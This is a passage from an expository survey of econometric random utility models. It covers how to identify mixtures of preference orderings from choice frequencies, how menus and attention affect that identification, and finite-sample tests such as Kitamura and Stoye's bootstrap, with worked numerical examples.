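so the condition holds. But a has a third of the choices in each menu of three, a quarter in each menu of four and a fifth in the full set. Under any ordinary mixture, the people who prefer a to b and also to at least one of c, d and e would make up 3(1/3) − 3(1/4) + 1/5 = 45% of the population. All of them would choose a over b, and only 44% of people do. No ordinary mixture fits, so no convex capacity fits either.

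With four alternatives the conjecture is correct, because the condition and regularity together imply all the relevant Block–Marschak inequalities. McClellon's other propositions have proofs, including one about choice among lotteries, where a continuity axiom takes the place of the higher inequalities. The core argument resembles older work that applied cooperative game theory to choices from pairs. For example, *A game theoretic approach to the binary stochastic choice problem* implicitly characterizes the pairwise frequencies consistent with a probability over orderings. Later authors do not seem to have pursued the conjecture. EconPapers, a bibliographic database for economics, listed only two citations of McClellon's paper in February 2026.

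### What the weights could mean

Non-additive weights are hard to interpret as shares of a population. If a quarter of people like c best and another quarter like d best, then half like either c or d best, whatever anyone knows about them. McClellon acknowledges that the population interpretation assumes an additive distribution and that it is unclear how to apply the result under that interpretation. An analyst who wants to keep population shares would do better to question whether menus really were independent of tastes. Without that independence, the four-alternative data would fit a population with ordinary shares, by Wang's theorem.

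McClellon is more hopeful about a single person whose choices vary, and suggests modelling her as if a capacity governed her random preferences. The difficulty seems much the same. If she actually draws an ordering on each occasion, the fraction of occasions on which she likes c or d best is again the fraction for c plus the fraction for d. A non-additive capacity therefore cannot be the frequency of her draws, and it has no other interpretation in the model. It may still be a compact way to record that her choices satisfy regularity.

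In McClellon's third interpretation, which he credits to Tomasz Strzalecki, the frequencies are an expert's predictions and the capacity describes her uncertainty about the true distribution of preferences. Beliefs, unlike head counts, need not be additive, so this reading avoids the objection about shares. But predictions that sum to one at every menu leave little room for uncertainty. If the expert thought that between 40% and 60% of people would choose a over b, her lower bounds for a and b would each be 0.4, for a sum of 0.8.

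The core argument creates a further problem. A capacity that explains more than the random utility model has an empty core, so it cannot be the lower bound of any set of probabilities. An expert who held such beliefs about one person's ordering, and paid up to the stated weight for a bet, would lose money for certain. Suppose she uses the four-alternative frequencies and buys six bets, each of which pays 1 if it is correct:

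| Bet | Price |
|---|---|
| a is best in {a, b, c} | 0.5 |
| a is best in {a, b, d} | 0.5 |
| b is better than a | 0.5 |
| b is best of all four | 0.25 |
| c is best of all four | 0.25 |
| d is best of all four | 0.25 |

She pays 2.25, but no ordering makes more than two of the bets correct. The same six choices form a list that violates the McFadden–Richter axiom. Her predictions would be reasonable if she thought people's preferences change with the menu, but then a weight on fixed orderings would not describe her beliefs.

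An expert's capacity is also hard to learn in practice. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to her report and what later happens, and it is proper if honest reporting is always best for her. McClellon cites a 2008 result by Christopher Chambers that no proper scoring rule exists for capacities. In 2015 McClellon described constructing scoring rules for stochastic predictions as ongoing work. The paper has been cited twice, which suggests that this reading has had little follow-up either.

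## Narrowing the set with more data or stronger restrictions

An analyst with only sales figures can say very little about the three-brand population, since rule 1 may have any share from zero to 90%. She can narrow this range by collecting better records or by making assumptions about menus and decision rules. Collecting records costs money but lets her assume less about behavior. Making assumptions avoids that expense and often narrows the range further, but the assumptions may be false, and she cannot always detect this from the data.

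The table gives the possible share of rule 1 in a population where each of the four menus occurs a quarter of the time.

| What the analyst has | What she assumes | Share of rule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales figures | Nothing about menus | 0 to 0.90 |
| Two purchases by each person | Tastes stay the same | 0.29 to 0.86 |
| Sales figures and menu frequencies | Nothing further | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Sales figures and menu frequencies | Menus are unrelated to tastes | 0.77 |

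### Counting menus separately from choices

Suppose the analyst has separate figures for menus and for sales. In the example, only a quarter of the population faced {b, c}, so at most 25% of people wanted a and could not find it. The share of rule 1 is therefore at most 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. Only rule 3 people buy a as a second choice, and they do so only from {a, b}, which another quarter of the population faced, so the share of rule 1 is at least 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35.

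Azrieli and Rehbeck add the assumption that the menu distribution is the same for everybody. They begin with a condition that any behavior must satisfy. People who face a menu inside K have to buy something in K, so

λ(K) ≥ Σ_{A ⊆ K} μ(A) for every set K of alternatives

They prove that whenever these inequalities hold, some mixture of preference orderings fits the data. The random utility model therefore has no testable implications here beyond the inequalities. The right side of the inequality is a belief function, and each corner of its core comes from adding the alternatives in some order. If we add them from worst to best under a preference ordering, each alternative receives the frequency of the menus in which it is the best option, which is how often it would be chosen in a population where everyone has that ordering. Every λ that satisfies the inequalities is a weighted average of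 corners, so a mixture of such populations produces it.

Restricting the list of orderings can be tested against sales data, because it removes corners from the set of sales figures that the orderings can explain. Azrieli and Rehbeck show that if every pair of alternatives sometimes occurs as a menu, dropping even one ordering rules out some sales figures. In the example, rules 1, 2 and 3 can explain just over half of the sales figures that all six orderings can explain. Sales of 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25 fit a population with 20% abc, 70% acb and 10% cab, but with only the three rules, rule 2's share would have to be −20%.

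Some restrictions are so strong that the data must satisfy an exact equation. If everybody ranks a first, brand a sells whenever it is available, so its share of sales must be exactly 75%. The observed share is 60%, which refutes this restriction. But the share would also fall below 75% if everybody did rank a first and the inventory system counted items in the storeroom as available.

A model can give an exact answer even if the data have not tested its assumptions. Under the Luce model, people choose each available alternative with a probability proportional to its fixed weight. Azrieli and Rehbeck show that this model fits almost any sales figures that satisfy the inequalities, and that the weights are unique if, for example, the full set sometimes occurs. In the three-brand data, the weights are about 0.72, 0.21 and 0.07, so 72% of people would choose brand a from a full shelf. With all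 six orderings allowed, that share could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, so the extra precision comes entirely from the Luce formula.

The analyst also cannot use these data to test whether menus are unrelated to tastes. If everyone who faced {a, b} followed rule 3, the mixture (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) could have produced these data, and the analyst would wrongly report that 77% of people follow rule 1. She might notice the error if she had data from a second region with the same tastes but different menu frequencies, because the data from the two regions would probably imply different mixtures.

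### Following the same people over time

In the three-brand example, people who follow rule 1 buy only a or b, rule 2 followers buy only b or c, and rule 3 followers buy only c or a. Anyone who switches brands therefore reveals her rule, even if the analyst knows nothing about menus. Suppose everyone makes two independent visits and is equally likely to face each of the four menus on each visit. Then 29% of people buy a once and b once, and all of them follow rule 1. Another 57% buy a twice or b twice and might follow rule 1.

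Linked choices can also separate Fishburn's two four-alternative populations, because they show whether the people who choose a over b also choose c over d. Lin cites 2026 work by Dutta and co-authors in which data on paths of binary choices uniquely identify the distribution of preferences.

Valentino Dardanoni and several co-authors use choice data to learn how many alternatives people can consider. Suppose everyone prefers brand a to b and b to c, and someone who can consider k brands considers k chosen at random. People who consider one brand buy each brand equally often. Those who consider two buy a two thirds of the time and b one third of the time, and those who consider all three always buy a. If the market shares of a, b and c are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then 30% of people consider one brand, 60% consider two and 10% consider all three.

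This calculation depends on knowing the preferences. If the analyst wrongly assumed that everybody ranks b first, a second and c last, she would calculate that 180% of people consider at most two brands, which is impossible and would reveal the mistake. The original answer is possible but could still be wrong, because the same sales also fit a population in which everyone considers every brand and people rank the brands in three different ways.

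*A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2022) summarizes two papers by Dardanoni's group. One assumes that the distribution of preferences is known and the menu is fixed, and gets more information from three choices by each consumer. The other recovers both preferences and attention, but it requires the joint distribution of choices across different menus and focuses on parametric models.

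All of this requires tastes to stay the same between choices. If each person draws abcd or badc afresh every time, all four combinations of choices from {a, b} and {c, d} are equally common. A stable population with equal numbers of abcd, abdc, badc and bacd would produce the same frequencies. Offering {a, b} twice would distinguish the two cases. Repeat purchases serve the same purpose in the three-brand example, where someone who buys all three brands over several visits cannot have followed one of the three rules throughout.

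*Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* uses simultaneous rather than repeated choices. Households chose one deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, for collision insurance and another for other damage to the car. Within each type of insurance, the prices a household faces for different deductibles all rise and fall together, so the paper relies on differences between the two types and assumes that one attitude to risk governs both choices. The paper acknowledges that people's choices in different settings often imply incompatible levels of risk aversion. Its model can attribute such choices to limited consideration even if they result from unstable tastes.

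### A minimum number of options

An analyst with no records of menus may still be willing to assume that everyone had at least a certain number of options. Barseghyan and colleagues apply this assumption to 111,890 American households that first bought collision insurance from one company between 1998 and 2007. The company offered deductibles of $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000, and about 65% of households chose $500. The researchers knew the prices and estimated each household's probability of a claim, which averaged 8.8% a year. They did not know which deductibles the sales agent quoted or which the household considered.

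They assume that every household chose from at least three of the five deductibles, but otherwise let menus depend on attitudes to risk in any way. Their assumptions about preferences are much stronger. Households maximize expected utility, and a single number describes each household's risk aversion. This number lies between 0 and 0.03, follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves) across households, and is unrelated to prices and claim probabilities.

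The table converts the results into risk premiums for a 10% chance of losing $1,000. A risk premium is the amount above the expected loss that a household would pay to avoid the risk. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Assumption about menus | Premium at average risk aversion | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three deductibles | $62 to $307 | $0 to $78 | $79 to $454 |
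| At least three, drawn uniformly at random | $115 to $117 | $86 to $88 | $142 to $145 |
| At least three, each deductible with its own probability of inclusion | $211 to $216 | $40 to $43 | $333 to $340 |

The last two rows add the assumption that menus are unrelated to risk aversion. Both give very narrow ranges for the average, but the two ranges are almost $100 apart. The data reject the uniform model because its estimates lie outside the region the weaker assumption allows.

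Earlier studies that assumed full menus often found high risk aversion. One estimate from Israel corresponds to a premium of $267. Barseghyan and colleagues show that much lower risk aversion could also explain their data, with at least a quarter of households practically indifferent to risk. Their range also includes $267, so they do not show that risk aversion is low.

Their data also show why assuming full menus is risky. The company charged the same amount to reduce the deductible from $250 to $200 as from $200 to $100. Suppose that amount is $6. A risk-neutral household would prefer $200 to $250 only if its claim probability was above 12%, and $200 to $100 only if it was below 6%. No household can meet both conditions, and reasonable levels of risk aversion hardly change this, yet 15.2% of households chose $200.

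The size of the menus can be estimated by also assuming that it is unrelated to risk aversion. Under that assumption, at most 24% of households could have considered all five deductibles, and at least 11% must have considered only three. It would therefore have been wrong to assume that every household considered at least four. A minimum of three is consistent with the data, but some households may still have considered only two, in which case the bounds on risk aversion could be wrong without any sign in the data.

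The conclusions about menus also depend on assuming expected utility. A household that chose $200 because it likes to avoid extremes would look like one with a limited menu. Adding random noise to choices hardly changes the bounds when the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the average price difference between neighboring deductibles. At 50%, the data are consistent with every household being indifferent to risk.

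### Structured attention

A minimum size does not restrict how attention changes when the menu changes. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that removing an alternative never makes a person less likely to consider a set that did not include it. Someone who reads only the first page of search results satisfies this condition, because removing a product from the second page does not change what she considers. The model applies to one person who chooses repeatedly, or to several people who share a preference ordering but differ in what they notice.

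Under this assumption, a violation of regularity reveals a preference. Suppose the share of a rises when c joins the menu. Sets without c cannot have become more likely, so the additional choices of a must come from sets that include c. The person therefore prefers a to c. If the share of c also rises when a joins some other menu, the same argument implies that she prefers c to a. The analyst then knows that the assumption about attention is wrong or that the choices come from people with different preferences.

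Kashaev and Aguiar extend the model to people with different preferences and assume that the distribution of preferences is the same at every menu. They show that neither this assumption nor the one about attention restricts the data on its own, but together they do. Suppose everybody chooses a from {a, b}, a from {a, c} and b from {b, d}, but chooses b from {a, b, d} and c from {a, c, d}. Those who choose b from {a, b, d} must have considered d, since otherwise somebody would have chosen b from {a, b}. Everybody therefore prefers b to d, and by the same argument c to d. A person could then choose d from {b, c, d} only if she considered nothing else. But she would then sometimes consider only d in {b, d} as well and choose it, which nobody does. The model therefore fails if anyone chooses d from {b, c, d}.

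If the data satisfy regularity, the analyst can learn nothing about preferences from this model. Suppose each person considers only one alternative, and considers a with probability ρ(a|A) when she faces menu A. Regularity ensures that these attention probabilities satisfy the model's assumption, and they reproduce the observed frequencies whatever people's preferences are. In the earlier three-brand data with choices from every menu, the random utility model gave exact shares of 60%, 30% and 10% to the three rules. Under limited attention, the same data are consistent with any shares.

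When regularity fails, the model can support strong but false conclusions if menus depend on tastes. On Wang's delivery platform, the share of a was 10% without c and 90% with it. The model implies that at least 80% of customers considered c and prefer a to it. If the pizza lovers ranked the restaurants bca rather than bac, the records would be identical, but only half of the customers would prefer a to c. The analyst could not detect the error from these records, but would find it if the platform assigned menus at random.

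### Orderings along a line

The analyst can also restrict the decision rules instead of the menus. Suppose she knows that everybody faces the four three-brand menus equally often, and that the brands come in three sizes, with b in the middle. She might assume that preferences are single-peaked, which here means that nobody ranks the middle size last.

| Orderings she allows | Share of abc |
|---|---|
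| All six | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| The four in which b is not last | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 | 0.77 |

With single-peaked preferences, everybody buys b at least a quarter of the time. If b had less than 25% of sales, the analyst would know the restriction was false. But b has 30%, so the data don't reject the restriction, even though the true population might be 30% abc, 40% acb, which is not single-peaked, and 30% bac.

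Under single crossing, a related restriction, the analyst can place the orderings in a line so that each pair of alternatives switches places at most once. Risk aversion is an example. According to *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, if someone prefers the safer of two lotteries, everyone more risk-averse does too. The paper adds that single crossing does not carry over to bundles of insurance choices when people consider only some of the bundles.

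The orderings abc, bac, bca and cba form such a line, and choices from pairs are enough to determine their shares:

Q(abc) = ρ(a|{a, b})

Q(abc) + Q(bac) = ρ(a|{a, c})

Q(abc) + Q(bac) + Q(bca) = ρ(b|{b, c})

In the earlier data with choices from every menu, 70% chose a over b and 60% chose a over c. With these frequencies, the share of bac would have to be −10%, so this line is wrong for that population.

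A wrong line can also pass the test. In the example with two indistinguishable populations, half of the people prefer a to b and half prefer c to d. The line abcd, abdc, badc gives equal shares of abcd and badc, and the line abdc, abcd, bacd gives equal shares of abdc and bacd. Both lines satisfy single crossing, fit every menu and give a unique answer. The choice frequencies don't favor either line, so the analyst needs other evidence for the order.

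### Expected utility over lotteries

The alternatives may have a structure that limits how people can rank them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if the alternatives are lotteries and everybody maximizes expected utility, the choice frequencies uniquely determine the distribution of preferences.

With prizes of $0, $50 and $100, we can set the utility of $0 to zero and that of $100 to one. A person's preferences then depend only on u, her utility for $50. She takes $50 for certain over a chance p of $100 if u is greater than p. If 80% of people take the $50 when p is 0.5 and 30% take it when p is 0.7, then 50% of people have a u between 0.5 and 0.7. The analyst can trace out the whole distribution of u by varying p.

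With more prizes, each person has several utilities, and the analyst needs their joint distribution. Lin gives a short proof that the analyst can learn it by comparing one lottery with slightly different ones. Each comparison shows how many people have a particular weighted sum of utilities below some number. By changing the lotteries, the analyst learns the distribution of every weighted sum, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem, these determine the joint distribution. Because a single choice between lotteries can combine several comparisons, the analyst can learn how many people prefer both a to b and c to d, which she could not learn with abstract alternatives.

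The result requires exact choice frequencies from a very large number of pairs, with the same distribution of preferences at each. It also assumes expected utility, which people often violate. Under disappointment aversion, another model from Gul, people give extra weight to outcomes that are worse than the overall value of the lottery. Suppose everybody has a utility of 0.5 for $50 but gives these worse outcomes double weight. They would be indifferent between $50 and a 67% chance of $100, so an analyst who assumes expected utility would conclude that their utility for $50 is 0.67.

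The analyst can catch this error by repeating the measurement with other lotteries. If she halves the probability of winning in both options, people with expected utility preferences will still be indifferent at p = 0.67, but the disappointment-averse people will be indifferent at p = 0.57. More generally, under expected utility she should recover the same distribution whichever lottery she starts from.

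The analyst may then want to allow a wider class of preferences, but the distribution may no longer be unique. Lin shows that it remains unique if everyone has disappointment-averse preferences, which add one parameter per person. It is not always unique for betweenness preferences, a wider class in which a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both.

With three prizes, the lotteries form a triangle, and the indifference curves of betweenness preferences are straight lines that need not be parallel. Lin's counterexample has two types who share the indifference line through the middle prize. Swapping their indifference lines below that line creates two new types. An equal mixture of the new types produces the same choice frequencies at every menu as an equal mixture of the original types. As in the four-alternative example, the analyst cannot tell from the data which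 upper set of indifference lines belongs with which lower set.

Weighted expected utility gives each prize a weight as well as a utility. With three prizes, all of a person's indifference lines meet at one point when extended. This rules out the exchange, and Lin proves that the distribution is unique. With four or more prizes, it need not be unique. Lin does not find a general explanation for when uniqueness holds. It does not seem to depend on the number of parameters, since the distribution is also unique in another model where preferences have infinitely many parameters.

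### A short list of named procedures

Decision rules do not have to maximize anything. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) uses twelve simple procedures to explain choices between two lotteries. One picks the lottery with the better worst outcome, and another picks the one with the better most likely outcome. Others compare regret or the most striking difference in payoffs. To represent inattention, one procedure always picks the left option and another always picks the right. If a procedure cannot rank the two lotteries, it drops out and the others share its weight.

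Seror lets the weights on the rules vary with observable features of the lotteries, such as how complex the trade-off is. The model requires a short list of rules and a formula that connects their weights to these features, rather than one Q for every menu.

Menus with the same features have the same weights, but the procedures that recommend the left option differ from menu to menu. Suppose there are only three procedures. If only procedure 1 recommends the left option in one menu and 50% of people choose it, procedure 1 has a weight of 0.5. If procedures 1 and 2 both recommend the left option in another menu with the same features and 80% choose it, procedure 2 has a weight of 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for procedure 3. With twelve procedures, the analyst needs eleven independent equations like these. She cannot separate the weights of two procedures that always recommend the same option.

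Seror applies the twelve-procedure model to 9,831 pairs of lotteries from a large online dataset. The model predicts the choice frequencies with a mean squared error of 0.0117, so a typical error is about 11 percentage points. The mean squared error is 0.0222 for a neural network based on expected utility and 0.0114 for the best benchmark, a more flexible mixture of theories. The twelve-procedure model therefore closes about 97% of the gap between the neural network and the best benchmark.

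About half of the weight goes to the two inattentive procedures. Seror finds this consistent with substantial inattention among online participants, but omitting a procedure from the list could also raise their weight. Every choice is either left or right, so these two procedures can account for part of any behavior that the list omits.

A bad list of procedures would probably predict poorly in new data, and it might produce weights that do not follow the formula. Seror reports that the model transfers well to an independent dataset, while the mixture of theories does much worse there. The twelve procedures also fit poorly when the choice frequencies are shuffled among menus, so the model cannot fit every dataset. These results suggest that the model predicts well, but they are weaker evidence that people use the named procedures, since a different list might predict equally well.

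### Treating a group of products as one alternative

Analysts often combine products into one alternative, such as the outside option in a study of the main breakfast cereals. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) shows that this can add a false restriction, because people choose among the actual products, and the group may contain different products in different menus.

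Suppose everybody ranks omelettes first, then cereal x, then pancakes, then cereal y. Where x is the only cereal in shops, half of the people can get omelettes and everyone else can get pancakes, so x has a share of 50%. Where shops also sell y, only 10% can get omelettes, so x has a share of 90%. An analyst who treats omelettes and pancakes as one alternative would see the share of x rise when y is added to the menu. She would reject the random utility model, even though everybody chooses by the same ranking.

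Liao and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes grouping safe. The first is that the products in each group are next to each other in everyone's ordering. Omelettes and pancakes fail this condition here because cereal x comes between them. The second is that the composition of the group does not depend on the menu. They therefore recommend grouping close substitutes whose availability does not vary systematically between markets.

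If neither condition holds, the error may not produce a violation of regularity, so the analyst might estimate a standard model without noticing the problem. In simulations by Liao and colleagues, the resulting bias was sometimes large enough to reverse the estimated ranking of two individual products.

An analyst who is unsure about the groups can use weaker tests. Choices from menus without groups must still satisfy the random utility model, and adding a group to such a menu must not raise the share of any individual product. Liao and colleagues prove that these are the only testable implications if the groups can contain enough different products.

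## Testing a mixture with a finite sample

The inequalities so far apply to exact choice frequencies. But the analyst estimates these frequencies from a sample, so an inequality that holds in the population may fail in her data.

### One inequality and 1,000 purchases

If the analyst knows nothing about menus, the share of rule 1 in the three-brand example is at most 0.9, because people who follow it never buy c. Suppose the 0.9 comes from a random sample of 1,000 purchases. Its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.0095. The analyst allows for sampling error by adding 1.645 standard errors, which raises the limit to about 0.916. A limit calculated this way is at least as high as the true one in about 95% of samples.

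Without the allowance, the analyst would often reject a correct mixture. If 90% of people follow rule 1 and c's true share of sales is exactly 10%, c's share will be above 10% in about half of all samples.

A larger sample lowers the limit towards 0.9, but no further. Similarly, a larger sample can narrow a range only up to a point. With contamination of ε = 0.2, the share of rule 1 is between 0.70 and 0.875. The lower end is 1.2 − λ(b) − 2λ(c), with a standard error of 0.021, and the upper end is 1 − λ(c)/0.8, with a standard error of 0.012. Moving each end outwards by 1.645 standard errors gives a range of 0.665 to 0.895. This range contains the true share in at least about 95% of samples, because the true share cannot be close to both ends at once. Most of the range's width would remain even if the analyst had a million purchases.

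### Several inequalities at once

Suppose the true mixture is (0.75, 0.25, 0), which is a corner of the identified set for ε = 0.2. Three of the six inequalities then hold with equality. If the analyst tests each one at the 5% level and rejects the mixture when any of them fails, she will reject it in about 12% of samples, although it is correct. She needs a joint test, which keeps the chance of any false rejection at 5%.

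The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of inequalities. With six inequalities, the allowance grows from 1.645 to about 2.4 standard errors. With the 1,022 inequalities for ten alternatives, it is about 3.9. This allowance is safe but often larger than necessary, because it also accounts for inequalities that have almost no chance of failing. For the mixture (0.75, 0.25, 0), for example, brand a must have at least 45% of sales, and it has 60%, almost ten standard errors more.

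A better test would allow only for inequalities that are close to failing, and would account for how they tend to fail together. Statisticians often estimate this kind of allowance with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data and measures how much the results vary. But the ordinary bootstrap can give the wrong allowance at the edge of a polytope. Suppose c has exactly 10% of sales in the population, but 9% in the analyst's sample. The bootstrap draws from that sample, so c exceeds 10% in only about one in eight of the new samples, compared with about half of real samples from the population. More data would not fix this, because the typical distance between the sample and the edge shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error.

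### The distance from the data to the model

Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, solve this problem for consumers who divide a budget among goods. The analyst sees a different sample of people at each set of prices and wants to know whether one distribution of preferences can explain all their purchases.

Suppose everyone has $12 to spend on two goods, x and y. At first both cost $1 per unit. Later x costs $2 and y costs $0.50. The two budget lines cross at 4 units of x and 8 of y. Someone who buys less than 4 units of x at the first prices could afford the same bundle at the second prices with money left over. Someone who buys more than 4 units of x at the second prices could afford that bundle at the first prices, again with money left over. A person who did both would prefer each bundle to the other. If everyone is consistent, the shares of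 people who make these two choices therefore sum to at most one.

This test depends only on which part of a budget line a purchase falls in. Kitamura and Stoye call these parts patches. With finitely many patches, there are finitely many consistent types, each of which picks one patch from every budget. This example has three types.

Let ρ̂_i be the estimated share of people who choose patch i from its budget, and let d_i be 1 if type d chooses that patch and 0 otherwise. The test statistic is

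J = N min_{Q ≥ 0} Σ_i ω_i (ρ̂_i − Σ_d Q(d) d_i)²

where N is the total sample size and the ω_i are fixed positive weights. J is the squared distance, scaled by N, from the data to the nearest frequencies that a mixture could produce. The minimization does not require the Q(d) to sum to one, so the set of possible points is a cone instead of a polytope. This does not weaken the condition, because the true shares on each budget sum to one and force the weights to do so as well.

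The analyst then has to decide how large J must be before she rejects the model. Kitamura and Stoye shrink the cone by giving every type a small minimum weight. These minimums add up to τ = √(log n/n), where n is the smallest number of people observed on any budget. With 1,000 people, τ is about 0.083. The analyst finds the point in the smaller cone closest to her data and shifts the bootstrap samples to center them on that point. She then measures the distance from each shifted sample to the smaller cone, and rejects the model at the 5% level if J is larger than 95% of these distances.

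Shrinking the cone matters because the analyst cannot tell from a sample whether an inequality holds with equality or with a little slack. Shrinking makes nearly binding inequalities bind at the new point, so bootstrap samples can violate them as easily as real samples might. Since τ falls more slowly than the sampling error, shrinking stops affecting inequalities with real slack once the sample is large. When Kitamura and Stoye left out this step in simulations, the test rejected true models too often.

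The method does not require a list of the inequalities, which would be impossible to compute in their application. Koida and Shirai (2024), in *A dual approach to nonparametric characterization for random utility models*, propose an explicit list. For any group of budgets, a consistent person must choose, from at least one budget, a bundle that is unaffordable under all the others. If everyone is consistent, the shares of people making such choices, summed over the budgets, must therefore be at least one. If the sum is 0.8, at most 80% of people can be consistent, and the analyst knows which budgets cause the problem.

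Koida and Shirai present these inequalities as necessary and sufficient, but with three goods they are not sufficient. Suppose there are three budgets, and on each one half of the people choose a bundle that is affordable under both other budgets, while the other half choose one that is affordable under neither. All the inequalities hold. But a consistent person can make the first kind of choice on only one of the three budgets, so the shares making that choice should sum to at most 1 across the budgets, and here they sum to 1.5. Kitamura and Stoye's list for three budgets includes this restriction.

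### British household budgets

Kitamura and Stoye applied their test to the UK Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999. They used 26,341 households with a car and at least one child, between 715 and 1,509 in each year. For each year they took the budget of a household with median spending and estimated how such households would divide it between food, services and other nondurable goods. They then separated out clothing and alcoholic drinks to get versions with four and five goods. Richer households may have different tastes, so Kitamura and Stoye used income to correct for the link between tastes and total spending.

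They ran 75 tests on blocks of seven or eight consecutive years. The largest involved 336,467 consistent types. In 67 of the tests, the estimated frequencies lay outside the set that consistent consumers could produce, but the smallest p-value was 0.13. Sampling error could therefore easily explain each of the violations.

Sampling error plausibly explains the many small violations. When prices change only slightly, two budget lines almost coincide, and the population shares whose sum cannot exceed one will add up to just below one. Separate estimates for each year will then often add up to slightly more than one. In one case between 1984 and 1991, the estimated sum was 1.006.

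The test may have missed real violations, so these results do not establish that British households were consistent. In a simulation with three budgets, the test rejected one inconsistent population in 33% of samples with 100 people per budget and in 98% with 1,000. The survey's samples are about the larger size, but smoothing and the income correction make its estimates less precise than simple shares. The test also assumes that the population's tastes stayed the same within each block of years, but Kitamura and Stoye acknowledge slow demographic change in the data.

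Other researchers have used the same bootstrap with weaker consistency requirements. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) rules out contradictions between any two budgets but allows cycles across three or more. The weaker requirement adds types to the model, so fewer datasets can contradict it.

### Demand at prices nobody has faced

The analyst can use the same types to predict demand at new prices. She adds the new budget to the list and works out which combinations of patches are consistent. Among the mixtures that match the observed frequencies, she then finds those with the highest and lowest demand on the new budget.

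Suppose the analyst has data only for the first prices in the two-good example, where 70% of people bought less than 4 units of x. At the second prices, these people cannot buy more than 4 units without contradicting their first choice. The other 30% could buy any amount up to 6 units, the most $12 buys. Average demand for x is therefore at most 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 units, and could be as low as zero. If the 70% comes from a sample of 1,000 people, the upper bound has a standard error of 0.029, and a one-sided 95% limit is about 4.65.

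Larger problems quickly become more complicated. An example in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) with only two goods, two observed budgets and one new budget already has 21 candidate types. In their work on counterfactual demand, Kitamura and Stoye derive the bounds for exact frequencies and refer to a paper by Rahul Deb and others for essentially the same statistical problem. They also warn that bounds for two new budgets should be calculated jointly, because separate calculations can give combinations of demands that no single population would produce.

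### Random choosers with different tastes

Random utility tests assume that each person has a definite ordering. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, also allows each person's own choices to be random. Each person has her own scale of values, and the further apart two options are on it, the more reliably she picks the better one. If she usually picks a over b and b over c, she must pick a over c at least as often as she makes either of the other two choices. Data pooled from many people often violate this condition. Differences in taste alone may explain these violations, which some researchers take as evidence that certain pairs are hard to compare.

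Si asks whether the overall frequencies could be an average over people who each satisfy the condition. For three options, this requires

1 ≤ ρ(a|{a, b}) + ρ(b|{b, c}) + ρ(c|{a, c}) ≤ 2

which is also the condition for random utility. Si shows that the two models fit exactly the same choices between pairs as long as there are at most six options. With seven or more, random choosers can produce frequencies that a mixture of fixed orderings cannot.

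Si's test also measures the distance from the data to a polytope, but corrects the bootstrap differently. It magnifies the difference between each bootstrap sample and the data, adds the result to the data, and divides the resulting change in distance to the polytope by the same factor. With 1,000 people and one of Si's two settings, this factor is about 3.2. In the earlier example, where c had 9% of a sample and 10% of the population, about 36% of the magnified samples would cross the edge instead of one in eight. This share approaches a half as the sample grows. In Si's simulations, the test rejected a population on the boundary about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

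An analyst who has only overall frequencies should also be able to use this method. To test a particular mixture, she can measure the distance from her estimate of λ to the core of the averaged capacity. The set of mixtures that pass contains the true one in about 95% of samples. To test whether any mixture fits, she can use the polytope of all sales figures that her rules and menu assumptions allow. The polytope's corners come from the cores of the individual rules, and it has six corners in the three-brand example with ε = 0.2.

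Si applied the model to an experiment by John Clithero, in which 31 people each chose once from all 136 pairs of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat beat fruit snacks only 61% of the time. If everyone had the same scale, the last figure would be at least 84%. Different tastes can explain all three figures:

| Ordering, best to worst | Share of people |
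|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

The second dataset, from Ekta Prashnani and colleagues, is about perception. People saw a reference image and two distorted versions, and chose the version that looked more like the reference. The dataset has 4,800 comparisons with 40 answers each. The next table gives the share of all groups of three options that violate each model.

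| Model | Snacks | Images |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for everyone | 41.8% | 29.8% |
| One ranking for everyone, but some pairs are harder to compare | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Different scales, no pair especially hard | 0% | 0.1% |

Differences between people therefore explain the apparent inconsistencies better than difficult comparisons do. The model with different scales is also more restrictive. It would fit completely random frequencies for three options 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the model with difficult comparisons. With five options, the figures are 5% and 12%.

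For the images, Si used half of the answers to find groups that violated the model and the other half to test those groups. The test rejected the model for one of the 22,400 groups of three and for 66 of the 174,720 groups of five. Every group of three snacks satisfied the model, so there were no violations to test. Si reports the same result for groups of four and five snacks, but this adds no evidence because the model imposes no conditions on groups of up to five beyond those on threes. It does impose further conditions on all 17 snacks together, which Si does not report testing.

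The fit does not prove that tastes differ, since some comparisons could also be difficult. Better evidence comes from another part of Clithero's experiment, where people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. Of the 31 people, 26 gave the same answer every time for both fruit snacks and M&M's. Nine always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences.

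Like the standard tests, Si's test assumes that people's preferences are unrelated to the menus they face. Si notes that this assumption may fail outside experiments, for example when price-sensitive customers go to discount stores.

### Lotteries that take effort to read

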